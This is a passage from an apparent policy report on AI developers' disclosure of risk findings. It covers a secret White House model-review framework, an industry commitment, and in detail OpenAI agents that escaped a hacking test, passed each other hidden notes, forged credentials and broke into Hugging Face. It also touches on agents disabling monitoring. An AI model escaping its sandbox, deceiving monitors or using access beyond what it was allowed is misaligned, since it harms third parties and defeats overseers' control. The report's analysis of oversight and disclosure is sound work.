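The order makes access subject to suitable requirements on the protection, "use" and disclosure of what a developer provides, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. "Use" could mean a limit on how the material may be used, but the order does not specify one. A president cannot create a privilege rule or a new public-records exemption by executive order, because both require an act of Congress. If an official broke a promise of confidentiality, the developer would need a separate contract or statute to rely on in court, because the order's final section denies anyone an enforceable right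 against the government. Davis Wright Tremaine listed the legal and confidentiality protections among the unanswered questions, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully before taking part.

### The framework that stayed secret

An official said the framework was complete by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Nolan, the companies agreed to the arrangement, which the administration did not plan to publish. One of her sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework.

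Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from such sources. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early versions. A group of officials from across the administration runs the review. During those 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. If this account is right, the review would briefly restrict internal use, which most other rules barely address, but only at the end of development, when the company's engineers might already have been using the model for months.

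After the meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that the exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on. The first release ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted, except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. *Trump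 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the group.

The refusal came with an index describing each withheld document. According to the summary of the index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

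The government said it withheld those 28 messages because officials had derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Developers have thus been giving the government commercial information as well as access to models, and the government has been using that information to decide which of their customers get access first. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the exchange began more than a month before the framework was complete.

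The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for both the framework and the messages. Congress passed that law to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. Using it to protect a customer list is understandable, but it is harder to see how it protects rules that the government wrote itself. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

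### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page statement. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while Mascellino (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

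The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, including whether the models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of each company's board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

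Under the system the White House helped to arrange, engineers report problems to directors, and none of these reports goes to a government. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

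The commitment could still help officials indirectly. If the developer in the hypothetical case followed it, an internal team and an outside auditor might both write about the deception finding, and directors would have read what they wrote. An authority with the power to demand documents could then demand those records, and the company could no longer plausibly claim that only a few engineers had known about the finding.

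### Does secrecy protect security?

In its letter of 30 October, the government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the benchmark. If the test were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which kinds of attack American officials fear most. Officials also need to keep secret any weaknesses they find in a model until the developer has fixed them.

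The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Publishing a general definition of a covered model, the list of agencies that receive such models or the limits on what those agencies may do with them would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The White House has also shared the framework with several large companies, some of which compete with firms that have not seen it. The public order already reveals the benchmark's existence, the NSA's role and the 30-day limit, and publishing those details has caused no obvious harm.

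Smaller developers object mainly on competitive grounds. Those that release open models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) makes a similar case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The exemption also spares these companies the cost and delay of a review, so its overall effect on them is uncertain. Large developers object to the classified criteria. Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, although the order lets it ask.

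Civil-society groups and legislators want publication for different and partly opposed reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, fears a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret terms invite corruption, abuse, and mistakes that openness could prevent.

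El-Mallawany's point about mistakes applies most directly to disclosure. The Midas Project checked OpenAI's disclosures against its promises, but outsiders cannot do the same for a participating company because the public does not know what the company has agreed to hand over. A developer could submit a model with half the relevant test results missing, perhaps without breaking the rules.

### When the recipient is also a customer or a political actor

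A developer deciding whether to volunteer a worrying finding has to consider what else the recipient wants from it. Under the June order, the NSA acts as part of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), which also buys AI. In early 2026 that department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, cites the dispute as evidence that the administration retaliates against AI companies that refuse to allow certain uses of their technology. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, which is suing the administration. Even a company that doesn't accept that the label was retaliation can see from the dispute that the department receiving its test results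 can also damage its business.

If the developer in the hypothetical case reported its finding to the NSA, procurement officers might reasonably hesitate to buy a model that switches off its own logs. A competitor that had seen the same behaviour but did not report it could then win the contract. In an unrelated dispute, officials could cite the finding as proof that the company's products were unreliable. A rule against using disclosures in procurement would reduce these risks. If the White House framework contains such a rule, participating companies may know about it, but their smaller competitors and the public do not.

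Ropes & Gray expects that companies that decline to take part may also face informal pressure or damage to their reputation, especially once their competitors have joined. If a company handed over its lawyers' memo because it feared losing favour with the government, a court would probably still treat the disclosure as voluntary, as in Marc Toberoff's case, and the company would lose the privilege.

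Political control can also affect what happens to a finding after officials receive it. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reports that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has little power to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In April 2026 it lost a director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of its parent institute as acting director. Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

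A testing centre with the president's attention might get better access to models and have more influence over what happens to them. But the same closeness could discourage companies from disclosing what they find. A company on bad terms with the White House would have reason to fear that officials would use its findings against it, while a company on good terms might expect officials not to act on its findings.

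## Who was told after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. When they got stuck on hard test questions, they inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and they got in using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the State of California have all published accounts, so outsiders can trace much of who knew what and when.

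### What OpenAI knew before the breach

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first signs to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not open files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. A few days later, agents in separate runs began leaving each other notes on the same server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in it. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

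On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents were using the server to exchange notes, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. On 6 July OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

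The first outsider warned in this chronology is JFrog, which received a vulnerability report. The report may not have mentioned that AI agents found the vulnerability. The chronology includes no contact with any government in May, June or early July.

One explanation is that the people who might have called an official did not understand what had happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating, although colleagues had seen the board about six weeks earlier. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

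Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its latest models widely only after weeks of discussion with government officials about how the models could be misused. It is not publicly known whether anyone in those talks mentioned what the agents had been doing on their own.

### From the breach to OpenAI's statement

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies. This is the first report to any authority in the public record, and it came from the victim, which could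 not yet name OpenAI as the source.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

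On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General later said that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report's timeline supports an account between these two. OpenAI's own alarm led it to the agents, but it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure, and the companies linked the agents to the break-in by comparing evidence. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alarm.

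The statement of 21 July does not mention a report to any authority. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED does not name the authorities or specify when they were told or what they heard. In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That could mean OpenAI briefed him privately in July, or that his staff read the news and contacted the company. OpenAI probably gave some officials information in confidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did so before the public announcement or whether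 those officials learned more than the public did.

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly once it realised its own models were responsible, but notes that Hugging Face had by then gone to the authorities. That seems fair, since OpenAI announced the incident one day after the discovery, well within the 15 days that California allows for a reportable incident.

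### What came out afterwards

The first statement left much unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating.

On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its statement to accompany a 23-page report from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It was notifying the owners directly. The next day it announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, and neither organisation is a public authority.

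OpenAI's technical report and the outside review both appeared on 26 August. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that OpenAI's report, unlike the reviewers', quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's blog post of the same day does quote the models at length, including an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing it. The missing employee reasoning matters more for disclosure, because it might explain why the warnings in May and June went no further. In describing the company's response, the technical report mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the two reviewers and the affected businesses, but no government body.

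The number of known victims kept growing. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September and disclosed that agents had sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. By 30 September it had issued 100 notices, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The number rose partly because the later notices also covered agents that had only posted unwanted material on other people's websites. The affected sites included government websites in Australia and the United States, so some governments have been victims as well as regulators.

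OpenAI's initial interpretation of the breach may have influenced whom it told. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to forbidden strategies on hard tasks. Companies know whom to tell about a security breach, such as the software vendor, the victim and the police, but there is much less agreement about whom to tell when a model misbehaves in training.

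Duball, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over claims that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the outside review. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. California's whistleblower rule does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would give the three little help if that was all they did.

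### Did California law require a report?

According to Pho, the state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out.

The first covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the published accounts do not report that anyone stole weights, and nobody was hurt.

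The next category is harm from a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight can qualify, but this one fell far below the law's thresholds for casualties or damage.

The third category is loss of control resulting in death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but again nobody was hurt. The broader draft of July 2025 would probably have covered the breach, because Hugging Face had to pay to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire forensic specialists.

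That leaves deception, which requires no injury but has several other conditions. Arnold and Llerena examined these in July and found each arguable.

They noted that public reporting did not yet show any attempt to hide, which bears on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The technical report has since supplied some evidence. Agents forged administrator credentials, which OpenAI's server accepted, and stored a hostile file under the name of a trusted one. A prosecutor could call these acts deceptive techniques that subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that fooling software is ordinary hacking, and that deceiving a developer means misleading the people who work there.

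The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than press accounts suggest. It applies only to the deception category, whereas KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", which implies that nothing that happens in a test is reportable. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, the loss-of-control category could have applied even during a test. The exclusion also covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software it has been given as a target, and Arnold and Llerena know of nothing in its design that contemplated an attack on a real company. Applying the exclusion to every hacking test, on the grounds that such tests invite trickery, would stretch the wording. Nor would an exclusion for evaluations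 cover the episodes in May, which took place in training runs, with tasks as ordinary as filling in a spreadsheet.

Arnold and Llerena think that the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. They reason that better hacking skills raise the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI, and that a breach with limited harm is far less serious than mass casualties. OpenAI's later conduct weakens this argument somewhat. In August it called the incident a "warning shot", paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A company can take such steps as a precaution without believing that catastrophic risk has materially increased, but it would have some trouble arguing in court that the event revealed nothing new about that risk.

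The state's position is therefore defensible, but the law does not compel it. Whether the deception category applied would have made little difference in July. If it did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to file, 15 days after it made the connection, but on 21 July it had already published more than the short filing would have required.

A broader reporting duty might have made a difference in May. If California required developers to report forbidden internet access by their models, OpenAI's report on the events of 26 May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes that the team that noticed the events would have told whoever files the reports, though it apparently did not tell the company's own incident responders. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the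 hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI could also have disclosed the breach through SB 53's other channel, the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Summaries written after July might well discuss it, but the public cannot tell whether any do.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and announced on 1 October that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena. His interest did not depend on SB 53, because a year earlier he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Duball adds that press reports the day before the subpoena described an escalating inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, into OpenAI and other developers. Fifteen states also joined to demand transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins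 Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. That wording is either loose or mistaken, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack.

Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. No court has tested these claims. How serious the incidents were also depends on what counts as a loss of control, since the term could cover both an agent that leaves a forbidden note on an internal server and one that breaks into another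 company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information with it. This contradicts the charge of stonewalling, but in the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri does not address the figure of 80 or say what the company handed over.

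The suit rests on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He is seeking court-ordered changes, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53 allows far higher penalties, but it would be awkward for the state to claim that OpenAI failed to report after saying that the threshold was not met. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or compliance with a company's own framework, while the complaint attacks OpenAI's safety assurances more broadly.

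The complaint's wording is slightly at odds with the state's reading of SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the language of the deception category. It also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the case of the hypothetical model that switched off its log, but these agents were already in use inside the company, so the evaluation exclusion would not apply.

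OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to the Attorney General's office, and within weeks it was in the opening pages of a public lawsuit. No restriction prevented the office from using it this way. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that information given to an investigator can become public, but also that OpenAI's refusal to provide details is presented in the same paragraphs as evidence of bad faith.

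### Disclosure after someone else's discovery

Anthropic reported up to three similar incidents on 30 July, Meta reported one on 6 August that occurred while it was testing an unreleased model, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI followed on 7 August, according to a newsletter by Gravestein. In late July, before Meta and Moonshot came forward, KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not necessarily mean that nothing had happened to them.

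OpenAI's announcement may have prompted these companies to search their own logs for behaviour they had not thought to look for. It may also have made disclosure easier, because a company that reports the second or third such incident attracts less attention than the first. One disclosure seems to have led to several more within about two weeks, all of them public. It is not known whether Anthropic or Meta had told an authority privately before then.

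OpenAI's record is harder to judge. While only its staff knew what the agents were doing, its chronology lists only one outside contact about it, a vulnerability report to JFrog. Once Hugging Face had gone public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, OpenAI announced its part within a day and published a long technical report within six weeks. The internal accounts suggest that OpenAI's leaders had not understood the earlier signs and so could not have disclosed them sooner, which is evidence against the view that it spoke only because it was about to be found out. On 20 July, the day before its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI had also announced that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub. KQED mentions no outside complaint that forced this announcement, though strangers could have seen the post.

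When someone else discovers an incident, most of the questions a developer would otherwise have to decide are already settled. The event is plainly real, a victim is waiting for an explanation, and staying silent is risky. Prompt disclosure under those conditions is weak evidence of what the same company would do about four bad runs out of fifty that nobody outside has noticed.

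## What do developers leave out, and how can outsiders tell?

To show that a company left something out, an outsider has to compare what it disclosed with what it knew at the time, and companies usually keep records of what they knew private. The known omissions are therefore a skewed sample, mostly from companies that let reviewers in, get sued, or leave traces on other people's websites. Anthropic appears in much of the evidence mainly because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR read the private versions. A developer that published little and gave outside reviewers no access would hardly appear.

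Most of the evidence also concerns what the public did not see. A passage missing from a published document may have reached Cal OES or CAISI in full, and outsiders have no way to check. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of its loss-of-control incidents. This is the clearest claim that a developer kept something from a government, but no court has tested it.

### How omissions come to light

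A reviewer with enough access can compare the private and public versions of a document, identify what the public one leaves out and judge whether it matters. The company may explain its cuts, but the reviewer cannot easily test the explanation without seeing the internal discussions about them.

Preparing material for a reviewer can also expose things the company had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It said it had relied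 on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. This looks like an honest mistake, since a company hiding an incident would be unlikely to publicise how it had missed it. But outsiders could not have told from the July statement whether Anthropic had missed the fourth incident or knowingly left it out.

Litigation is better at establishing intent, because a court can compel a company to produce its internal messages. For example, the chemical maker DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a substance used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. Documents that a lawyer obtained in a private lawsuit two decades later helped the US Environmental Protection Agency accuse the company of breaking its duty to report the finding. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. But litigation takes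 years, and a complaint gives only one side's account. California's suit against OpenAI is still at the complaint stage.

Employees and leakers can describe conversations that nobody wrote down, including any in which managers decided not to disclose something. But they may have seen only part of a decision or have a grievance against the company, and outsiders cannot easily judge either if the leaker is anonymous. A genuine leaked document can still mislead if a later version corrected it.

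Independent datasets come from records the developer does not control, such as the logs of websites an AI agent visited. These datasets can show that something happened and when, sometimes to the minute, but they reveal almost nothing about intent, because a website's log does not record whether anyone at the developer noticed.

### Four ways of managing information about risk

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort the ways companies obstruct knowledge of risk into four types. A company's conduct can fit one of these types without any intent to mislead, so the AI examples that follow illustrate the practices but do not establish a motive.

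The first type is called information generation, which means influencing what research people do and how. Drug makers have sometimes tested a new product against too low a dose of a rival's drug, which makes the new product look better without any false data. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

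Information visibility concerns who gets to see a finding. DuPont's silence about PFOA is an example from the chemical industry. In AI, the most obvious example is redaction, which Anthropic used heavily in a METR assessment published in November. Ezell and Bucknall also include what a company's own staff can see. In July, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board that colleagues had found in May, which is a case of poor internal visibility whether or not anyone intended it.

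A company can also shape how far people trust a piece of evidence and what they take it to mean, which Ezell and Bucknall call perceived credibility. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Anthropic's handling of its hacking incidents is a far milder case. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded in September that this reasoning was biased, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). The facts of the incidents had not changed, but the July account gave readers less reason to worry about the models than the later one did.

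The last type is information acknowledgment, where a company avoids or limits its recognition of a risk. The heads of seven American tobacco companies did this in 1994, when they told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the report's private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

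### Telling a justified omission from a strategic one

Some omissions protect people outside the company, or the company's legitimate property. A developer should not publish instructions for a weapon, a map of its security system or a training method that cost it millions to develop. Other omissions are strategic and protect the company from embarrassment, regulation or lost sales. The two are hard to tell apart because the same omission can serve both purposes and a company will naturally give the more respectable reason.

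One test is whether the company would still have left the finding out if it had been reassuring. In the hypothetical case, the exact commands the model used to switch off its log could help somebody attack a monitoring system, so the developer would have grounds to withhold them even if the model's attempt had failed. The count of four bad runs in fifty contains no such detail. If the model had behaved well in all fifty, the company would probably have put the figure in a system card, so leaving it out when the result is bad looks strategic.

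Outsiders can rarely see what a company would have disclosed if its results had been the opposite, but they can look for indirect evidence. A company that publishes favourable results in more detail than unfavourable ones of the same kind is probably choosing what to disclose based on how it makes the company look. Outsiders have more reason to trust a company that marks each gap, says roughly what is missing, and lets an independent reviewer read the full text and report whether the missing part matters.

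Anthropic's statement about its research speed is a difficult case for this test. The company treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early-warning threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so it matters whether the figure is above or below two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

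Anthropic could defend leaving out the numbers, because a precise estimate might tell competitors how much they could gain from using AI in the same way. But concern for trade secrets does not explain why it published "not yet" and left out "it seems plausible we do exceed" a factor of two, which would have told competitors little more. In the company's favour, its central estimate supported what it published, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the public version, noted that the company rated this risk as low with noticeably less conviction than before. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one.

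### Unreleased models and internal use

The April 2026 study *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* examines what developers could reveal about the models they use internally to do research, write code or maintain infrastructure. It includes models that are also sold to the public, since these can do equally sensitive work inside the company. For each kind of information, it weighs the benefits of disclosure against the risks and suggests ways to reduce those risks.

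| Kind of information | What a developer could disclose | Main risks | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models | Reveals strategy; may push competitors to speed up | A short delay, or normalised figures; full detail only to regulators or under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; invites scrutiny | A broad public summary, with detail for trusted outsiders |
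| Safety measures | Monitoring systems, and how they did when staff tried to fool them | Helps attackers or a misaligned model evade them; exposes weak practices | Redacted public accounts; secure transfer of the rest |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Exposes weak processes; may discourage the company from examining itself | Confidential outside review |

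Some of the risks in the table, such as helping an attacker evade a monitor, would justify an omission. Others, such as exposing weak practices, give a company a reason to keep quiet, but no one else has a reason to want that. A confidential channel deals fairly well with the first group. According to the study, the channel cannot fully deal with the second, because a regulator who reads the report in private may still find the company's practices inadequate.

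The study recommends starting with four disclosures that it describes as valuable and easy to provide: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, what safety measures apply to those internal models, and how much of the training process humans review. It proposes an update every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Under the first disclosure, the hypothetical developer would report that it monitors attempts to disable logs, but not necessarily the four runs in which an attempt succeeded.

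The study acknowledges that a reader without access to the models cannot check such a report, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their published safety frameworks leave a written record. This argument is more convincing for false statements than for omissions, because later evidence can disprove a developer's statement that it found no deception, but a report that doesn't mention deception makes no claim to disprove.

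Developers have begun to disclose some of this in public. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Anthropic revealed its staff had "heavily used" an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. Model 2 was more capable than Anthropic's best commercial model at the time. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, with a section on the limitations. This is more than California law requires developers to tell Cal OES in their confidential quarterly summaries, which have no set contents. It is unknown whether Cal OES received more than the public did, or received it earlier.

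Even a full set of published test results can mislead outsiders about how developers use their models internally. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, told reporters that companies may run models internally with safeguards off and without much safety testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan inferred from the summer's incidents that published evaluations may not have represented the settings where companies had used the models. He did not name a specific case.

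### System cards and transparency scores

A missing system card is one of the few omissions that outsiders can detect without help, because a model's release date is public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both happened before California began to require such documents. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in September 2026 relied on the same kind of check. A late card proves only that the company released the model first. The company might have been hiding a bad result, rushing, or still running the tests. Officials who had tested the model before release might already have known what the card would contain.

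Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure disclosure more broadly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it builds a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Companies can submit their own information, and the researchers gather public material on those that do not. In the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

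Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, since the researchers added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. A yes-or-no indicator records whether a company discloses a kind of information, not whether the information is complete, so a system card could omit the deception finding and still score well on every indicator about risk. The index measures only what is public, so a company with a low score might still tell governments a great deal.

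### Redacted risk reports

The most direct evidence that an omission changed a reader's judgement comes from METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the company's internal version. Anthropic claimed that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

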